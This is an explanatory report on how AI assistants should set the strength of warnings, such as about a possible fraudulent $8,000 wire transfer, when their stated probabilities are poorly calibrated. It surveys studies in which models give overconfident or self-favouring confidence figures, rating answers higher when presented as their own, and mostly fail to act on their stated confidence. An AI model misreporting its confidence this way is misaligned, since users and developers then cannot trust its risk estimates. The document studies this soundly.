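# Whether an AI system with unreliable confidence estimates should scale warnings to them

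## Warnings, probabilities and calibration

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People also bring them plans, some of which end badly, as when a patient stops taking a medicine, a traveller books a connection that is too tight, or a buyer pays a seller who does not exist. The assistant can say nothing about the danger, mention it briefly, or firmly urge the user to stop and check. A warning's strength is how hard the assistant pushes.

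An AI assistant can do harm by warning users too little or too much. In one document, Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to volunteer information that a user would want, and lists excessive warnings and caveats among the faults that make it "more annoying and less useful". The usual way to balance these risks is to scale a warning to the probability and severity of the harm. The most readily available probability is the assistant's own estimate, which it will state if a user or developer asks (researchers call this verbalized confidence). But these estimates are often wrong in systematic ways. What should the strength of a warning depend on when the estimated probability is unreliable?

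### A wire transfer and three possible warnings

Suppose a user is about to wire $8,000 to an online seller who may be a fraud, and the assistant puts the chance of fraud at 3%. Let p be the true probability, meaning the share of frauds among transfers that look the same to the assistant. The costs below are made up for illustration.

If the assistant stays silent, the expected cost is 8,000p. A note costs $20 in every case, for the user's time and irritation, and prevents 30% of the losses, so the expected cost is 20 + 5,600p. A firm warning costs $200 in every case because it delays the purchase and sometimes stops an honest sale. It prevents 80% of the losses, so the expected cost is 200 + 1,600p.

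| True probability of fraud | Silence | Note | Firm warning | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $40 | $48 | $208 | Silence |
| 3% | $240 | $188 | $248 | Note |
| 9% | $720 | $524 | $344 | Firm warning |

A warning threshold is the true probability above which a stronger warning does more good than a weaker one. Silence and the note have the same expected loss when 8,000p = 20 + 5,600p, which gives p = 20/2,400, or 0.83%. The note and the firm warning have the same expected loss when 20 + 5,600p = 200 + 1,600p, which gives p = 180/4,000, or 4.5%. The assistant should say nothing below 0.83%, add the note between 0.83% and 4.5%, and warn firmly above 4.5%.

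Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades and call it the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, describes its simplest form, in which a user can pay C to avoid a loss L and should do so whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to deciding whether a possibly faulty answer should go to review. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%. The wire transfer differs only in that each warning prevents part of the loss. The note costs $20 and prevents 30% of the $8,000 loss, and moving up to a firm warning costs another $180 and prevents another 50%.

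The second threshold also follows from comparing mistakes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which covers hazard warnings at several levels, gives the best threshold as the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The threshold was 25% where a community judged a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, and 20% where a miss was judged four times as bad. In the wire transfer, a firm warning about an honest seller wastes $180 more than a note would. A note about a real fraud costs $3,820 more than a firm warning would ($5,620 against $1,800). A miss is therefore about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is again 180/(180 + 3,820) = 4.5%.

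The thresholds also depend on severity, measured by the size of the loss. With the same two warnings at the same price, they rise to about 17% and 90% for a $400 transfer and fall to 0.083% and 0.45% for an $80,000 transfer.

If the assistant states a probability of 3% when the truth is 9%, it adds a note where it should have warned firmly, which costs $180 more ($524 against $344). If it states 9% when the truth is 3%, it warns firmly where a note would have done, which costs $60 more ($248 against $188). Both errors are six points, but the first costs three times as much because the extra cost of choosing the wrong one of these two warnings is $4,000 times the distance between the true probability and the 4.5% threshold. That distance is 4.5 points when the truth is 9% and 1.5 points when it is 3%. Because the true probability can be much further above the threshold than below it, under-warning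 can cost up to $3,820 extra, while over-warning can cost at most $180 extra.

Many errors in a stated probability do no harm. If the assistant states 3% and the true probability is 4%, the note is the right warning either way. *Every pooling rule has its world* makes the general point that a wrong forecast adds loss only when it and the true probability imply different actions.

### Calibration and discrimination

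Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Likewise, if the assistant gives each of 100 transfers a 3% chance of going to a fraudster, about three should. If nine do, the assistant is miscalibrated at 3%.

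Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities rank harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever their absolute size. A common measure is the chance that a randomly picked harmful case has a higher number than a randomly picked harmless one. If two fraudulent transfers are rated 9% and 2%, and three honest ones 1%, 1% and 3%, the fraudulent transfer has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, so discrimination is 83%. Dividing every number by three leaves discrimination at 83% because the order stays the same. But the transfer rated 9% is now rated 3%, so a system that scales its warnings to these numbers would give a note instead of a firm warning.

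Medicine provides a real example of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart disease risk, which an outside study had tested on two million patients. The models discriminated almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on the measure above), but the one with the lower score was well calibrated and the other overstated the risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the other selected 206.

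Two summary figures for miscalibration recur in the literature. Both start by sorting the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and frequency, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |f_k − s_k|

Here n is the number of cases, n_k the number in group k, s_k the group's average stated probability and f_k the frequency of the harm in it. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap, which Guo and colleagues recommend watching in high-risk applications. Take 1,000 invented transfers:

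| Stated probability | Transfers | Frauds | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2 points |
| 3% | 100 | 9 | 9% | 6 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.2 points, and the MCE is 20 points. Neither figure is a good guide to the damage. The 20-point and 2-point gaps do no damage, because a firm warning is right at both 70% and 90%, and a note is right at both 1% and 3%. All the damage comes from the middle row, which adds only 0.6 points to the ECE. In that row, the assistant gives 100 notes that should have been firm warnings, at a cost of $180 each, or $18,000 in total.

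The ECE also depends on how the transfers are grouped. If all 1,000 are in one group, the average stated probability is 10.1% and the fraud rate is 10.3%, so the ECE drops to 0.2 points even though the assistant hasn't changed. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls the ECE a biased and inconsistent estimator because its value varies with the arbitrary number and width of the groups.

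Simeone also points out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about the case at hand. An assistant that stated 10.3% for every one of the 1,000 transfers would have no calibration error. It would also give a firm warning on every transfer, and the warnings and remaining losses would cost $364,800 in total. The miscalibrated assistant in the table costs $334,800 if its numbers are taken at face value, and would cost $316,800 with the same three groups and correct numbers. Calibration therefore helps, but here the ability to tell suspicious transfers from the rest is worth more.

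### Confidence in an answer and the probability of harm

The 3% in the example is the probability that a plan ends in harm, but most research on the calibration of language models, the systems underneath AI assistants, concerns the probability that an output is correct. Guo and colleagues define confidence this way, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise measures calibration from a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output is right. If the user asked only how to fill in the bank's form, the assistant can rightly be 99% sure that its instructions are correct even if the money will go to a thief.

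If the question is "Is this seller a fraud?", 97% confidence in the answer "no" amounts to a 3% probability of fraud. An assistant that is 97% confident and right 91% of the time seems only slightly overconfident. But for the user with $8,000 at stake, the probability of fraud is 9%, which is three times what the assistant stated and above the threshold for a warning.

When a model is reported to be "well calibrated", it is therefore worth checking what its numbers were calibrated to. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the target was how often each answer occurs in a body of text, rather than whether any event holds. A language model also assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that these internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the model's stated confidence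 is not, or the reverse. Stated confidence may not even be an estimate of correctness. In experiments on four models, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Because these experiments tested confidence in answers, they cannot settle whether stated probabilities of harm have the same flaw.

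Professional forecasters also distinguish how likely an event is from how good the grounds for that estimate are. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for American intelligence analysts, forbid putting a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel on climate science, also reports the two on separate scales. "About 3%" and "on thin evidence" are both useful things to tell the user about the seller, but thin evidence doesn't by itself raise or lower the 3%.

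Expressing probabilities in words adds further imprecision. On the intelligence scale, "remote" covers 1% to 5%. That range includes the 4.5% threshold, so the word doesn't show whether a risk calls for a note or a firm warning. Language models also attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). If a model uses these words with the same meanings it assigns when reading them, users will infer a lower risk than the model estimated.

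### Overconfidence at both ends

Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%, so an overconfident assistant understates the risk of unlikely harms rather than exaggerating it. *Perioperative risk scores*, a paper on the scores doctors use to estimate the risks of surgery, illustrates this with an overconfident model that might put the risk near 100% in a group where 75% of patients suffer the outcome, and near 0% in a group where 25% do.

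Statisticians measure how extreme a set of estimates is with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimates are well spread and below 1 when they are too extreme. If a model has no other calibration error, its estimates can be corrected by converting each stated probability to odds, raising the odds to the power of the slope, and converting the result back to a probability. At a slope of two thirds, a stated 3% (odds of 0.031) becomes odds of 0.099, or 9%, and a stated 97% becomes 91%. Van Calster and colleagues report a similar slope, 0.63, for a model of coronary artery disease on patients in Innsbruck, though that model also overstated risk in general.

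An overconfident assistant warns too little about unlikely harms. If it states almost 0% for an $8,000 transfer whose true risk is 25%, it gives no warning, at an expected cost of $2,000, which is $1,400 more than the $600 cost of a firm warning. It also warns too much about likely harms, but only when the threshold for a firm warning lies between the true risk and its estimate. Overstating 75% as nearly 100% changes nothing on the $8,000 transfer, where a firm warning was right anyway. On a $400 transfer, where a firm warning is worthwhile only above 90%, the same overstatement leads to a firm warning at an expected cost of $260 instead of a note at $230, a loss of $30.

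### Four candidate rules

The confidence-weighted rule compares the stated probability with the threshold without any further information about its reliability, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls taking it at face value. At a stated 3%, the user gets a note. The severity-only rule ignores the stated probability and considers only how bad the outcome would be, so an $8,000 loss brings the same warning whether the assistant states 3% or 9%. The discounted rule first corrects the stated probability using an estimate of its reliability, and if this raises 3% to 9%, the user gets a firm warning. The robust rule assumes only a limit on how far off the stated probability can be, and moves the threshold to minimize the worst possible regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best warning.

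## How the probabilities stated by current assistants go wrong

Which of the four rules works best depends on how large the errors in stated probabilities are, whether the probabilities are too high or too low, and whether the errors are consistent across questions. An assistant with small errors can use its stated probabilities unadjusted, and errors that are always in the same direction are easy to correct. Most of the evidence on current models comes from quiz-like tests, in which a model answers a question and then states how likely the answer is to be right.

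### Fifteen models and 200 private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. Fifty questions need spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty need exact arithmetic in several steps, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, and fifty ask for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, each time giving the probability that its answer was right as a whole number from 0 to 100.

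The benchmark grades these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875.

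That comparison is harsh on the models because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that gets 67% of the answers right and states 67% every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores about 0.22. The fourth column below gives the score each model would have reached by stating its overall accuracy for every question.

| | Right answers | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy | ECE |
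|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 points |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 12.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 16.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than calibrated guessing, but its stated probabilities score better than a constant probability would, so they help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities score slightly worse than a constant. Flash-Lite would have done far better by giving 55% every time. Nearly all its stated probabilities are either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they have little to do with whether the answer is right.

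The assistants also erred in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence in all four categories. Flash-Lite stated far too much on the spatial and word questions, but slightly too little on the unknowable ones. If assistants made the same errors when asked "Is this seller a fraud?", an overconfident "no" would understate the risk of fraud and an underconfident "no" would overstate it. Overstating the risk is usually the less harmful mistake on the $8,000 transfer.

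On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right more than one time in four. The prompt had told them that 25 means a random guess, so they may have repeated a number that a question about an unknown seller would not include.

Accuracy also varies with a model's size and settings. Within each generation, the larger model had the better (lower) Brier score. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 at its high one, and a user may never see which setting is in use. Newer models don't always do better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's newest models in the test and did worse than the previous generation. Anthropic and Google have both released newer models since then, and their calibration could be better or worse.

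The human result deserves little weight. It comes from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute per question. The two best models beat this person by 0.002, which is less than their variation between runs (0.006 and 0.012).

### Where the stated number comes from

When a user asks a language model for a percentage, the model writes the digits token by token, like any other text, without looking up how often similar answers have been right.

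Assistants, like people, tend to state probabilities as round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that on one task the ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. This rounding would be a problem in the wire-transfer example, because the range of fraud risk where a note is right contains no multiple of 5%. An assistant that rounded the risk to the nearest 5% would say nothing at 0%, give a firm warning at 5%, and never give the note.

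The probability a model states seems to partly reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* measured how well the same confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well they separated answers the model later kept from answers it withdrew in favour of "I don't know". Over eight models and four sets of questions, the score for separating kept from withdrawn answers was higher by 16 points on average. In the four models without extended reasoning, numerical confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, stated 100 for over 98% of the questions in a difficult benchmark on which none of the four models got half the answers right.

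This kind of gap could also arise if the stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of being right, because a model that withdrew every answer below some level of confidence would make its confidence a very good predictor of withdrawals. To test this, the same paper removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer options, which were the best available sign of being right. The remainder still predicted withdrawals (a median of 64%) but not correctness (49%), so the stated confidence depends partly on something unrelated to whether the answer is right. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, which makes those probabilities a poor basis for the test.

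Tuning a model to follow instructions and hold conversations appears to make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the tuned versions of six open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. The researchers gave the models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The ECE of these percentages averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 points for the tuned models in their usual chat format. Both figures are so high partly because three of every four options were wrong, and the models gave high percentages to many of those too. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that tuning has this effect because people prefer assistants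 that sound sure, so training on human preferences rewards high numbers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed only the apparent author of the answer, placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B, and was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study. The same bias appeared, usually smaller, in mathematics problems and open-ended questions. The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for a confidence figure.

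The bias could matter for warnings if it extends from answers to advice. An assistant might then state a lower risk of fraud for a seller if it had recommended that seller than if the user had found the seller alone. The study did not test advice, and the models had not actually chosen most of the answers attributed to them.

The percentages for the four options should also have totalled 100%, since exactly one option was right, but the average total was above 100% for every way of asking and ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own. For a yes-or-no question about fraud, 97% confidence in "no" therefore does not reliably imply a 3% probability of fraud, because the same model can give a figure far above 3% when asked about "yes".

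Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small models with about three billion parameters each. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced only its answer with the correct one. In some cases, the model then stated much lower confidence in the correct answer than it had in its own mistake. A circuit of 3,000 internal connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of this difference. Cutting these connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. The circuit was largely the same for different sets of questions, and it responded to the answer given, almost regardless of whether that answer was right.

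Weakening the circuit improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering the circuit's ten most important components cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. The setting that gave the 2-point ECE did not give the best Brier score, which suggests that strong steering also removes useful differences in confidence between answers. Gains on MMLU were smaller, about a third in one model and just over half in the other. The result shows that a small part of a model can cause overconfidence, but the largest model Zhao and colleagues checked had seven billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the much larger commercial assistants.

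### Wording, subject and difficulty

A consistent error is much easier to deal with than one that shifts. Small changes in how a user phrases a request have little effect on stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The stated confidence varied by only one or two points as long as the answer kept its meaning.

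This steadiness is a problem when the answers differ in meaning. When a model sampled several answers to the same question, its confidence differed by only about three to seven points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Two contradictory answers therefore get nearly the same score, even though at least one must be wrong. Xia and colleagues also simulated an estimator based only on the difficulty of the question. It had almost no calibration error and a discrimination of 83%, so good results on the usual measures don't prove that confidence depends on the answer.

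The wording of the confidence question has a larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a request for a whole number from 0 to 100 with a second format, and the answers had a correlation of 0.126. Under a threshold set in advance, any correlation below 0.60 would count against treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model. The experiments included models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so larger assistants may be steadier.

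The choice of scale also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models from several families bunch their answers on a few values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gives a better signal than the usual 0 to 100. But the shorter scale's coarseness is a problem for small risks, since each step is five percentage points and the entire range in which a note is the right response falls between the first two values.

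The subject changes the error far more than the phrasing of the request does. For the same 11 models, Xia and colleagues found an average ECE of 15 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 61 points on PopQA. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports a similar spread. Across a range of tasks, its models stated average confidences between 74% and 97%, while their actual error rates ran from 3% for producing data in a fixed format to 80% for open questions. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), changing the domain also affected how well most models explained the likelihood of an event in words, with no consistent pattern. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected and had by far the best score.

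The difficulty of the questions explains part of this. Across all of Michael and colleagues' question sets, the 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and when judging whether a given answer was made up. On science trivia and school reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes too little with difficulty, so that it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

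### Probabilities of real events

Fraud has a probability somewhere between 0% and 100%, unlike a quiz question, which has a fixed answer. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues built to vary difficulty without changing anything else, is the closest of these tests to estimating the chance of fraud. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age of death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%.

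In LifeEval, the models overstated an unlikely event and understated a likely one. An overconfident "no" to the fraud question instead understates an unlikely event. The direction of the error may therefore depend on whether a developer asks the assistant for the probability of fraud or for its confidence in an answer. The LifeEval results can't show whether this is so, because the unlikely event was that the model's own guess was correct, and a model could overstate that because it is biased toward its own answers.

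The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5% across LifeEval, where the true average was 54.2%, and their stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. The chat models stated an average of 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%, with a correlation of 0.48. Life tables are public and may have been in the models' training data, and few kinds of harm have statistics this good.

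Forecasts of future events give mixed results. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. The probabilities roughly matched how often each result occurred and showed no consistent bias. However, this check used the average of the seven forecasts, and averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, so a single model may do worse. The models also stated an overall confidence in each forecast. The outcome they thought most likely occurred in 49.8% of the matches where this confidence was lowest and 73.1% of those where it was highest. The confidence is therefore useful for ranking forecasts, but the paper warns against reading it as a probability.

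Results on broader questions are less favourable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events, and mostly did worse than the base rate. It also cites 2024 work in which systems that could look up information were nearly as well calibrated as human crowds. An assistant that can search for complaints about a seller may therefore state better probabilities than one that can't.

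The smallest errors come from a task with plenty of data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by language models saw other AI agents' results on cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated how often a given agent would succeed. The ECE was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. An error of four points hardly matters for a success rate around 40%, but for the wire transfer it is wider than the whole range of risks that call for a note, and it could turn a 5% risk, which calls for a firm warning, into a stated 1%.

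None of these studies asked a model how likely a user's own plan was to end in harm and then checked what happened to the user. The quiz tests can't substitute for such a study, partly because they measure small risks too coarsely. To compute the ECE, ffrench-Constant and colleagues, like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, sort stated probabilities into groups ten points wide. Confidences of 91% and 97% in the answer "not a fraud" fall into the same group, although they call for different warnings.

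A warning rule therefore can't rely on the error having the same direction in all models and domains. Raising every stated risk would help an assistant as overconfident as Flash-Lite. But an assistant as underconfident as Claude Opus 4.6 already overstates small risks, so the same adjustment would make it give even more unnecessary warnings. The adjustment could also fail within a single model, since most of the models Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

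## Scaling the warning to the stated probability

The confidence-weighted rule treats the stated probability as accurate. It needs no record of how earlier estimates turned out, so a developer can use it from the first day. However, the mathematical result that justifies it holds only for calibrated probabilities.

### Why calibrated probabilities are enough

Suppose the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Of the transfers to which it gives a 3% chance of fraud, three in every hundred go to a fraudster. On these transfers, a note costs $188 on average, silence costs $240 and a firm warning costs $248. These are the same expected costs that the assistant would calculate from its stated probability, so the option it calculates to be cheapest is the cheapest on average for these users. The same argument applies to every other stated probability, so no other way of turning stated probabilities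 into warnings can cost less overall.

This holds for any dollar amounts and any number of warnings, as long as the cost depends only on the warning and on whether the harm occurs. One calibrated probability therefore serves every user, whatever they have at stake. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, call such predictions trustworthy. They cite Foster and Vohra's 1999 observation that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts the forecasts could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently swapping one action for another, such as every note for a firm warning. A miscalibrated number always hurts somebody. For example, if the assistant states 3% when the true probability is 9%, anyone whose threshold lies between the two will act wrongly.

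The result covers only policies that rely on the stated number alone, so trusting an assistant that states the average fraud rate for every transfer is optimal only among those policies. Calibration also requires no knowledge beyond past outcomes. Hu and Wu describe a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster with only this knowledge can become calibrated in the long run, even against an opponent who chooses each day's weather to spoil the forecast. The forecaster has to pick its numbers partly at random. Otherwise the opponent could make the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and rainy whenever it isn't, and the calibration error would never fall below 50 points.

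Calibration also has to hold among cases with the same costs. Suppose the assistant states 3% for 100 transfers and three of them are frauds, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Twenty are for $8,000 and include two of the frauds, while the other 80 are for $400 and include one. The risk on the large transfers is then 10%, and the rule gives a note where a firm warning would save an average of $220 per transfer. If thieves prefer larger sums, a calibration check that pools all transfers won't show that the large ones are riskier than stated.

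### What miscalibration costs

Hu and Wu measure miscalibration by how much people lose when they act on the stated probabilities. For a single decision, such as which warning to give on an $8,000 transfer, the loss is the average payoff from trusting the true frequencies minus the average payoff from trusting the stated probabilities. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limits on the payoffs only set the unit, since doubling every payoff doubles the loss.

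In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half, the forecaster gives 60%, and it rains on 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because they would do the same with the correct numbers. But someone who hates getting wet and takes an umbrella at 30% or more does lose, because they carry one on the days with a stated 40%, when the true chance is only 20%.

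The same is true of the wire transfer. The miscalibrated assistant from the earlier example, with an ECE of 4.2 points, stated 1% for 800 transfers (true frequency 3%), 3% for 100 (true frequency 9%) and 90% for 100 (true frequency 70%). The table shows what these errors would cost if all 1,000 transfers were of a given size.

| Size of transfer | Note worthwhile above | Firm warning worthwhile above | Average loss from miscalibration |
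|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3.3% | 18% | $3.40 |
| $8,000 | 0.83% | 4.5% | $18 |
| $20,000 | 0.33% | 1.8% | $96 |
| $80,000 | 0.083% | 0.45% | $0 |

At $20,000, the 800 transfers with a stated probability of 1% get a note, although their true frequency of 3% warrants a firm warning. At $80,000, every stated probability and true frequency is above the 0.45% threshold for a firm warning, so all users get one and the errors do no harm. Miscalibration therefore doesn't always do more harm when more money is at stake.

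A developer who knows only the ECE can still bound the loss. Hu and Wu prove that the CDL lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 4.2 points, the loss on the worst decision is between 0.18% and 8.4% of the range of payoffs, or up to $672 per $8,000 transfer. The actual loss is $18. The upper bound is loose because it has to cover every decision, including those whose thresholds fall in the worst places.

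For current assistants, the limit is too loose to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 6.9 points on the quiz questions of Confidence Bench, one of the best results among the models. If its fraud estimates were equally well calibrated, the limit would still allow a loss of $1,104 on an $8,000 transfer. Giving everyone a firm warning, whatever the estimate, costs a total of $248 at a fraud risk of 3%, which is less than the loss the limit allows. A developer needs to know how large the errors are near the thresholds that matter.

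### When a badly calibrated number is still worth using

As the 1,000 transfers showed, a miscalibrated number can be more useful than a calibrated but uninformative one. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who states a 25% chance of rain before every dry day and 75% before every wet day, with equal numbers of each. Another forecaster states 50% every day and is perfectly calibrated. A person who trusts the miscalibrated forecaster does at least as well, whatever decision they face.

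A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every wet day is miscalibrated. Compared with a constant forecast of 50%, these forecasts can change someone's choice only in favour of an option that does at least as well in the weather that occurs. The miscalibration is therefore harmless relative to the constant forecast, though stating 0% on the dry days and 100% on the wet days would be better still.

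The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. If a stated probability lies between the overall average and the true frequency for that group of cases, trusting it is never worse than trusting the average. The advantage of one action over another changes linearly with the probability, so an action that becomes the better choice between the average and the stated value is still better at the true frequency, which lies further in the same direction. For example, if 10% of all transfers are frauds and a certain group has a true rate of 2%, an assistant that states 6% for the group is wrong by a factor of three but can't do worse than one that states 10%. This guarantee doesn't apply to an assistant that states 0.5%, because that is below the true rate.

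Overshooting can make estimates that rank risks correctly worse than a single estimate for every transfer. Suppose an assistant states a probability of 0.5% for half of the $8,000 transfers, when the true probability is 5%, and 4% for the other half, when the true probability is 15%. The confidence-weighted rule gives the first group no warning, at an average cost of $400 per transfer, and the second group a note, at an average cost of $860, so the overall average is $630. If the assistant stated the true average of 10% for every transfer, it would give firm warnings throughout, at an average cost of $360.

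Hu and Wu discuss a measure of this danger called U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the most that anyone could gain by replacing all the forecasts with the best single constant. A value of zero means that nobody would be better off using the base rate instead, but the numbers can still be miscalibrated, as the forecaster with 25% and 75% shows.

Some current models fail this test on quiz questions. On Confidence Bench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 had worse Brier scores than they would have gotten by always stating their overall accuracy. Because the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the losses from yes-or-no decisions over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, a user of either model would do better to ignore its numbers at one or more thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far better than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy.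 This doesn't prove that its numbers help at every threshold, but it makes the confidence-weighted rule a much more reasonable choice for that model.

### Whether models act on their own numbers

Everything so far assumes that something compares the number with the threshold. A developer can write ordinary software to do this. Describing the stakes to the assistant and letting it choose its own warning is simpler, but this works only if the assistant acts on its estimates.

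*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called RiskEval, in which a model can answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The prompt states λ, which ranges from 0.1 to 100. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model should answer only when its confidence is above about 9% if λ is 0.1, 50% if λ is 1, 91% if λ is 10, and 99% if λ is 100.

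The wire transfer falls in this range. A missed fraud is about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to λ = 21 and a threshold of 95.5% confidence in the answer "not a fraud". A model that answers when it should abstain makes the same kind of mistake as an assistant that reassures the user when it should warn them firmly.

Wang and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult expert questions, as well as on graduate-level science questions and school mathematics problems. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. The models failed when deciding whether to answer, and instructing them to use their confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

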